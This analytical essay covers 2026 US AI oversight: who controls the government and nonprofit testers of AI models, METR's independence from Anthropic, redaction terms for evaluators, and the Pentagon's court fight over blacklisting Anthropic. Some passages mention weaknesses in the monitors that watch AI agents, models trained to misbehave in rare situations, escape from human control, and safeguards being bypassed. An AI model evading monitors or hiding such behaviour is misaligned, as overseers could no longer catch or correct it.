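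The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received Open Philanthropy grants, co-sponsored California's SB 1047 in 2024, when the bill still included a state agency that Anthropic asked legislators to remove. If the group had been working for Anthropic's commercial benefit, it would have had little reason to sponsor a version that Anthropic wanted to weaken.

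## Who tests AI models and who controls the testers

When officials cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30, they also cut the time anyone outside the company would have to look for danger. Nobody can learn what a model can do by reading its code, so officials and voters depend on testers: the developer's own staff, outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR, and government centres such as the Commerce Department's CAISI. Whoever controls a tester can change what the public learns, often without altering any results.

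Control over testers works through appointments, budgets, access to models, the choice of tests and publication. A director decides which dangers to look for and how firmly to word a warning. Testers who can use only the finished product can't see how the model behaves with its safeguards removed. A test of biological knowledge doesn't measure a model's ability to hack. An official can mislead the public without publishing anything false by releasing reassuring results and withholding alarming ones.

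Funding also affects how likely testers are to find dangerous behavior. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of every 1,000. A tester who can afford 500 runs has a 39% chance of seeing it at least once. A tester with eight times the money can afford 4,000 runs and has a 98% chance. Even if both are honest, the one with less money will more often than not report that it found nothing.

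All of these powers have proper uses. Somebody has to appoint the director, and publishing some test results would help attackers. A critic who alleges distortion therefore has to find a result that somebody changed, suppressed or avoided looking for, because a president's or company's control over a tester doesn't prove distortion by itself.

### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as director of CAISI on a Monday in April 2026, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a *Washington Post* story relayed by Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials were worried that he had worked for Anthropic. The *Post*'s sources were anonymous.

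The Commerce Department gave a blander account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a new director may well still be in onboarding on his fourth day. They do differ over who made the decision and why, and Commerce gave no reason. The *Post*'s explanation relies on anonymous sources, but it is probably right, because departments rarely replace a director in his first week on a whim, and Hegseth had moved against Anthropic only two months before.

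Officials had some reason to worry about a director who had recently worked for a company he would be testing. Federal ethics rules usually bar new officials for a year from cases that involve a recent employer, unless the agency gives permission. That would have been awkward at CAISI, since Anthropic makes some of the models it most needs to test. Still, the White House had waived David Sacks's conflicts, and he kept hundreds of technology investments, while the objection to Burns was a past job. The cases do differ in a way that favors the White House, because Sacks mostly worked on policies for a whole industry, whereas a test of Claude concerns one company.

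Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he was hard to portray as an Anthropic loyalist. He resigned on 20 July after about three months. Commerce's statement to the Daily Signal named Arvind Raman as acting director but gave no reason for the resignation (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). Raman already had a full-time job running the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency that houses CAISI.

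Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* counts three testing chiefs the administration had lost in about a year. Commerce said in July that it might name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still empty in November. An acting head with another agency to run has less time to argue for the centre's budget or resist pressure over a report, whether or not anyone intended that.

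### The halt to publication

Until June 2026 the centre published some of its results. In September 2025, for example, it reported on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The centre also published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026.

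Those findings were useful to anyone choosing a model. They also suited the American companies that compete with DeepSeek and an administration that wants the world to use American AI. In late 2024, under President Biden, the institute and its British counterpart had published pre-release tests of American models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The choice of what to test and publish can favour one side even when every number is correct.

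On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross on 26 June about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. His letter, which Senator Budd's office (2026) released, also explains that the order moved some testing elsewhere by putting the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

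Budd did not object to any of this. He praised the NSA's expertise and agreed with the effort to secure critical infrastructure. But he argued that open results help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI had used its public reports to warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible". Because Budd is a senator from the president's own party and accepted the order, his complaint is a better sign that the halt did harm than an opponent's would be.

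There are strong reasons to keep test questions and attack methods secret. A developer that knows the questions can train its next model to pass, and someone who reads a detailed report on how a model broke into a network could learn to do it too. But these reasons seldom justify withholding the fact that a test took place, or a summary of how the model did.

The administration has also kept the testing framework secret. Officials finished it in August, but CBS News reported in September that the White House had not released it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Democrats in Congress were still pressing for it in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but Cairncross's office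 then declined to produce key documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without the framework, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed a demanding test or an easy one, or whether two companies faced the same test.

### Moving the centre towards the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the plan from The Information, which cited a White House official. That official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. A senior Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six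 months earlier. If so, the White House's involvement began with Commerce's consent, around the time Burns left and well before the June order.

A month later the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

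There are good arguments for the change. Hacking tests now involve classified work with the NSA, and officials who work near the other security offices can more easily obtain intelligence and settle disputes over who tests what. The quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross in the spring showed how badly such disputes needed settling. A centre with the president's attention might also get more staff and money, as some people told the Associated Press. Test results also can't affect White House decisions unless someone there reads them.

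Critics told the Associated Press they feared that officials would alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Muting is more likely, because altering a result requires a scientist to cooperate or stay quiet, while a superior can mute a finding by not releasing the report. The informal arrangement makes such interference harder to trace than an official transfer would, since there may be no written record of who asked for what. The pressure could also work against a company, since an administration that is fighting Anthropic might want the company's models to look worse than they are.

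Nobody has publicly identified a CAISI finding that officials changed. That would have been more reassuring in 2025, when people could read the reports and compare them with other tests of the same models. Now they have little to compare. In July, for instance, it was Anthropic, the company being tested, that told the public CAISI's researchers agreed the company's safeguards on the models in the June 2026 order were extraordinarily strong.

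The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. A company that wanted to escape scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for a better-funded tester unless it expected federal testing to replace state laws. OpenAI had proposed something like this in March 2025, so its request fits both a wish for good testing and a wish to preempt state laws.

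### The charge against METR

METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. It tests whether AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, and increasingly examines developers' safety practices. It has far more money than CAISI. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, about seven times the government centre's yearly allocation, though donors may pay them over several years.

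*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think evaluators like METR are too close to the companies they test. Critics also point to METR's ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear an AI catastrophe. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

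The most extensive criticism came from SE Gyges (2026), whose newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* concludes that it is not. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

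Coefficient Giving, the foundation of the Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz, funded the Alignment Research Center while METR was still part of it. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient had funded. SE Gyges suspects everyone understood that the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. It also told Curi that Christiano had joined the OpenAI board only after the investigation ended. That does not fully settle the concern, since people usually discuss a board seat for some time before they take it. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to test its models. Christiano's career supports their argument, since he founded the Alignment Research Center and later led safety work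 at the government's testing centre. Excluding everyone with such connections would rule out many of the people who know how to run the tests.

METR accepts free tokens, the units of model use that developers sell. SE Gyges counts this as payment. The federal car-safety agency avoids a similar problem by buying the cars it crashes from ordinary dealers. METR could pay for access to released models, and probably should, now that it has the money. But unreleased models aren't on sale to the public, so METR would depend on the developer's cooperation for the most important tests even if it paid for the tokens.

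METR's publications about Anthropic are better evidence than its staff's friendships. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the argument relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It published its original review beside a later version that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections.

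An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have left out the miscounted answer. In November METR went further in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR staff have also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

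Yet in both reviews METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion. If the risk really was low, a fully independent evaluator would have accepted it too, so the reviews can't rule out a bias that appears only when a finding could block a release. METR's independence would face a harder test if it thought a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic had already scheduled the launch.

### Who can redact or delay a report

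Developers have given evaluators better terms in the past few months, but every arrangement leaves the company some control over what the public reads.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's review of misalignment risks at Anthropic, October 2026 | An internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, and did neither |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews with staff | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
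| METR's team inside Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The oldest terms look the worst, though they did no visible harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments and did not change their conclusions. But a veto can still influence a review without being used, because reviewers who know about it may soften a draft before they send it, and readers cannot check whether they did.

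On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists what the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise and independence. Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Accenture seems to meet Anthropic's standard for independence less clearly than METR does, because it makes money by helping clients use Claude.

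The right to redact mattered a great deal. METR spent eleven weeks, with the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times.

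METR could publish these conclusions freely, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

This reason is believable, and if faster progress is the danger, it is a safety argument as well as a commercial one. It is also convenient for Anthropic. Amodei's case for pacing the frontier depends on the claim that AI has begun to accelerate its own development. METR's estimate supports that claim, and Anthropic chose which evidence the public could examine. METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much was withheld, but they still have to trust METR about what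 the withheld evidence shows.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that evidence about AI risk should be open to scrutiny because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Accountants can audit a company in private because they agree on what a correct set of books looks like, but AI evaluators have no such agreement. If they judge the risk in private, other scientists can't find their mistakes, and the field can't develop shared standards. The same objection applies to classified government tests.

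Full openness would also carry risks, since some evidence would help hackers or competitors, and evaluators can leak too. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But companies can share a lot without serious harm. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models early in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marks.

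OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. An assessor may presumably refuse a request to delay publication, but one that hopes for access to the next model has a reason to agree. Even a short delay can matter, because a warning about a model is much less useful after the developer has replaced it. Having four assessors helps, because if one agrees to wait and another publishes, outsiders can ask why.

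Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges's best objection is that a bank can't tell a government supervisor to leave, whereas Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. But bank supervision has also been less independent than either of them allows. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched from one federal regulator to another, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was funded by fees from the lenders it oversaw. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. AI companies that choose their own evaluators have even more freedom to look for a lenient one.

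### Testers with more protection

Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because an investigator may have to conclude that the department's own regulators helped cause an accident. The UK AI Security Institute's work is much closer to CAISI's, but the institute has little of the NTSB's legal protection.

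| Point of control | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | NTSB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appointment | Officials can replace the director within days | Works within a government department, under ministers | Five members with five-year terms, whom the Senate confirms; at most three from one party |
| Budget | $10 million a year | About eight times as much | Sends its request to Congress at the same time as to the president |
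| Access | Companies volunteer | Companies volunteer | Legal right to inspect evidence and issue subpoenas |
| Choice of tests | Commerce and the White House | The institute, within ministers' priorities | The law requires it to investigate civil aviation accidents |
| Publication | Stopped in mid-2026 | Publishes selected results | Must publish its reports |

The NTSB also uses industry experts without letting them write the conclusions. After a crash, the manufacturer's engineers help investigators establish the facts, since few other people know the aircraft as well. The board's own staff then do the analysis and draft the report. An AI evaluator could similarly get help from the developer's engineers, who know the model best, while its own staff decide how dangerous the model is.

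The comparison has limits. The NTSB usually investigates after an accident, while people who fear an AI catastrophe want someone to find the danger beforehand. It can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, though the Transportation Department must respond to them within 90 days. Its independence isn't secure either. The law allows a president to remove a board member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued. The administration's lawyers have argued that such limits on the president's power are unconstitutional.

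Britain's AI Security Institute has depended on funding and custom more than on law. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister could do to it most of what the White House has done to CAISI. Ministers have already influenced its choice of tests. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But it has continued to publish its work, including a December 2025 report that drew on tests of more than 30 models. Publishing is probably easier for it because the British government has fewer frontier developers to protect.

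Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who signed the June letter about the Anthropic order, wants Congress to make CAISI a permanent unit of NIST, according to MeriTalk. This would make it harder for a president to close the centre, but it would still be within the Commerce Department, which NIST is part of. To make CAISI much more like the NTSB, the same law would have to give the director a fixed term, give the centre the right to test frontier models, and require it to publish at least a summary of every result.

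## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic and how courts test official motives

The Pentagon had to explain to judges why it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, because the company sued in two courts. The Commerce Department never faced that requirement over its replacement of Collin Burns. The lawsuits brought out emails, an internal memo and sworn statements about a decision that officials would normally have made in private. A federal judge in California concluded that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its views. A divided appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel decision.

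### From contract talks to a blacklist

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

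In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its in-house AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

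Both sides also argued in public. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, and Amodei published an essay that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the two men met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence.

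Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and told his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March.

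### What the label does and whom Congress had in mind

A designation lets the Pentagon shut a supplier out of certain contracts and stop other contractors from using its products in that work. Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) distinguished. Section 3252 of the military procurement code covers national security systems, such as those that run weapons or process intelligence. It defines the danger as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert such a system. In 2010, Congress was worried about malicious code and counterfeit parts in a global supply chain, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists.

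The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate its design or operation. Companies challenge designations under this act directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one there and one before Lin.

Neither statute allows the Pentagon to bar its contractors from all dealings with a supplier, and the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to do so. But the announcement alone could do a lot of damage. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about it, and the company estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

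### The case for each side

The Pentagon's case begins with civilian control of the military. Elected officials and the laws Congress passes determine what the armed forces may do, and an unelected supplier should not add limits of its own. The department said it could not let a private company dictate how it used a tool in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the two limits. If they did, a commander would understandably object.

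The department has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. This makes its demand less alarming, but also makes it harder to see how limits on those uses would have hindered it. The department answers that it wanted to avoid disputes in the middle of an operation over what a contract term covers.

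In a memo of 2 March, Michael made the more serious claim that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He later cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

Anthropic argues that a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. The Pentagon had other suppliers and an offer of help with switching. Instead, it labeled an American company a potential saboteur, which Anthropic says was punishment for stating its views. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to leave, writing in March that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic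 ban*, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore have broken the law in how it responded, even if it is right about who should set the terms.

### How a court looks for a hidden motive

Officials rarely admit to punishing a critic, so courts have developed indirect tests. The main one for free speech comes from *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle*, a 1977 Supreme Court case. An Ohio school board declined to rehire a teacher, Fred Doyle, after he phoned a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress. He had also made obscene gestures at students. The Court wanted to protect Doyle from being punished for the call, without letting the call save his job if the board would have dropped him anyway.

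A person or company that alleges retaliation must now show three things:

- the Constitution protected what it said;
- the government did something that would deter an ordinary person from speaking;
- the speech was a substantial reason for the government's action.

The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could lawfully have done so.

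Under administrative law, courts examine the reasons an agency gives for its decision. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision to drop a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Regulators had concluded that drivers would detach the belts, but hadn't explained why they didn't require airbags instead. The Court held that an agency acts unlawfully if it ignores an important part of the problem or gives reasons that contradict its own evidence, so even a sincere official can fail this test.

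In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a cabinet secretary's explanation for his decision as contrived. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he had added a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. The record showed that he had wanted the question long before, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court thought the evidence could have supported adding the question. Judges usually avoid investigating officials' private thoughts, and an official may have political motives as well as the stated one, but Ross's stated reason had little to do with his decision.

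### The California rulings

Lin first ruled on 26 March, issuing a preliminary injunction. At that stage a judge decides only whether the challenger will probably win and would suffer serious harm while waiting. She suspended the Section 3252 measures and Trump's order to the agencies, and wrote that the record "strongly suggests" the stated reasons were a pretext, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026).

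Her ruling of 27 August was final in her court. She granted summary judgment, which lets a judge rule without a trial when the parties don't genuinely dispute the important facts. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and acted outside Section 3252. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

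Timing was an important part of Lin's evidence. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying it on Monday, and Hegseth signed on Tuesday. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. The statute also requires a discussion of milder measures, and Lin could not find one.

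The government's explanation also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no rebuttal. A week later Michael wrote only about the danger of tampering in future versions, each of which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before installing.

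On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking. Lin thought the email showed that officials did not really fear sabotage. Her reading is more convincing, because a department that believed a supplier might sabotage its software would have no reason to hurry to sign a new contract with it. The Defense Production Act threat also supports her reading, since officials would be unlikely to force a suspected saboteur to supply them.

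All this is strong evidence that fear of sabotage was not the main reason for the blacklisting, but weaker evidence that the main reason was Anthropic's speech. The government argued that it would have done the same to a company that refused its terms quietly. Hegseth's ultimatum supports that, because it required Anthropic to sign, not to stay silent. Lin answered that the government's lawyers now feared Anthropic would secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, so signing would not have saved the company. This exposes an inconsistency in the government's position, but it doesn't show what Hegseth would have done in February if Anthropic had signed.

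Michael's memo is better evidence for her. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic had also kept the same two limits for about two years before anyone called it a security risk. The ban on all business with defence contractors is harder to interpret because anger at the refusal could explain it just as well as anger at the publicity, though neither would be a security reason.

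The government has more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that this extra freedom did not apply, because a customer does not forbid thousands of other companies from dealing with a supplier. She added that Anthropic would have won even if it had. At the July hearing, she asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

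### Why judges defer on national security

Judges defer more to officials on national security because the government may have secret intelligence, its specialists know more about military threats, and the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. A judge who wrongly blocks a security measure may also put lives at risk. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, despite his earlier remarks about Muslims, because it thought the order had a plausible security basis. In 2026 the appeals court that covers California rejected a retaliation claim by federal workers' unions on similar grounds. The order they challenged contained no hostile language, though talking points issued with it did.

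Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had expressed their hostility in the orders themselves. She also had little reason to assume that the government knew more than it could disclose, since it had filed its entire administrative record in public. The government could still claim expertise, however, and the D.C. Circuit gave that claim much more weight than she did.

On 8 April three judges of that court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military purchasing during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges accepted that Anthropic would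 probably suffer some irreparable harm and promised to decide the case quickly. The Pentagon reconsidered the designation in early June and upheld it.

The same judges ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas also wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority also held that Hegseth had not violated the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with them about how the act's definition of a supply-chain risk applied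 to Anthropic.

Differences between the cases explain part of the split. An American company with strict contract terms fits "any person" more easily than "adversary". The D.C. Circuit also reviewed only the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its own supply chain, while Lin considered a government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors. It is easier to believe that the Pentagon would have taken the narrower step anyway. But the judges disagreed about how much to trust Hegseth's account.

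In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own words describe different threats. His concern is reasonable, because almost any software company could redesign its product to refuse some tasks. If that ability and a lack of trust are enough, the act covers any supplier that quarrels with the Pentagon. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint about uncertainty for contractors.

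The decision is also hard to reconcile with a D.C. Circuit ruling from five weeks earlier. In that case, the court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company. Hesai's listing stayed in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. Anthropic argues that the 2018 act required the same warning. Hegseth had skipped it on the grounds that the matter was urgent.

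### Where the cases stand

| Date in 2026 | Court | Kind of ruling | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Preliminary | Suspended the Section 3252 designation, the boycott and Trump's order to agencies |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Preliminary | Left the designation under the 2018 act in force |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Final in that court, open to appeal | Found retaliation and struck down the Section 3252 designation |
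| 25 September | D.C. Circuit, three judges | Final unless a higher court or the full D.C. Circuit changes it | Upheld the designation under the 2018 act |

Neither dispute is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

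The government was expected to appeal the August ruling in California, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Its earlier appeal against the preliminary injunction had been on hold at both sides' request while they waited for the D.C. Circuit. If the two appeals courts disagree about the First Amendment, the Supreme Court will be more likely to step in.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its sales to defence contractors for non-military work. The ruling does not require anyone to buy Claude, and the Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

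### Terms of use and measured danger

The courts were judging a dispute over contract terms, and neither assessed how dangerous Claude is. Lin decided that Anthropic had a right to say Claude couldn't safely control a weapon, not whether that was true. Katsas and Rao found that Hegseth could reasonably fear tampering by Anthropic, but they did not find that the company had tampered with a model or planned to.

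Testers could check Anthropic's claim about weapons by putting Claude through simulated battles, counting how often it attacked the wrong target, and comparing its error rate with that of trained soldiers. Amodei said the company's view came from training and testing Claude, but Lin's order cites no error rate. A similar test could not settle the argument about surveillance, because a more accurate system for watching Americans might be a greater threat to their liberty.

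The Pentagon's fear of hidden changes also reflects a real safety problem, since a developer might be able to train a model to misbehave in rare situations that testers never try. But the government conceded that the risk is no greater with Claude than with any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. A policy designed to reduce that risk would check every supplier's models for tampering, whereas the Pentagon singled out Anthropic because it did not trust the company.

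The case has consequences for safety policy because a limit on use is one of the few safeguards a developer can impose on a customer. In a brief to Lin, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage experts from discussing how someone might misuse AI. Michael listed Anthropic's public statements among his reasons for distrusting the company, which would weaken the Pentagon's position if it argued that suppliers are free to warn about their products without writing the warnings into contracts.

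Lin's findings are also a good reason to examine the administration's later actions against Anthropic closely. But they can't settle whether the June 2026 order was a pretext, because the Commerce Department issued it under a different law and cited a specific danger in Anthropic's models.

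## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in two courts, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came a day after the White House heard that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Commerce feared what other people might do with the models, whereas the Pentagon had said it feared what Anthropic might do to Claude. The order is the fullest public case of a government safety action with a disputed motive, because outsiders can check several parts of the story.

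### From release to shutdown

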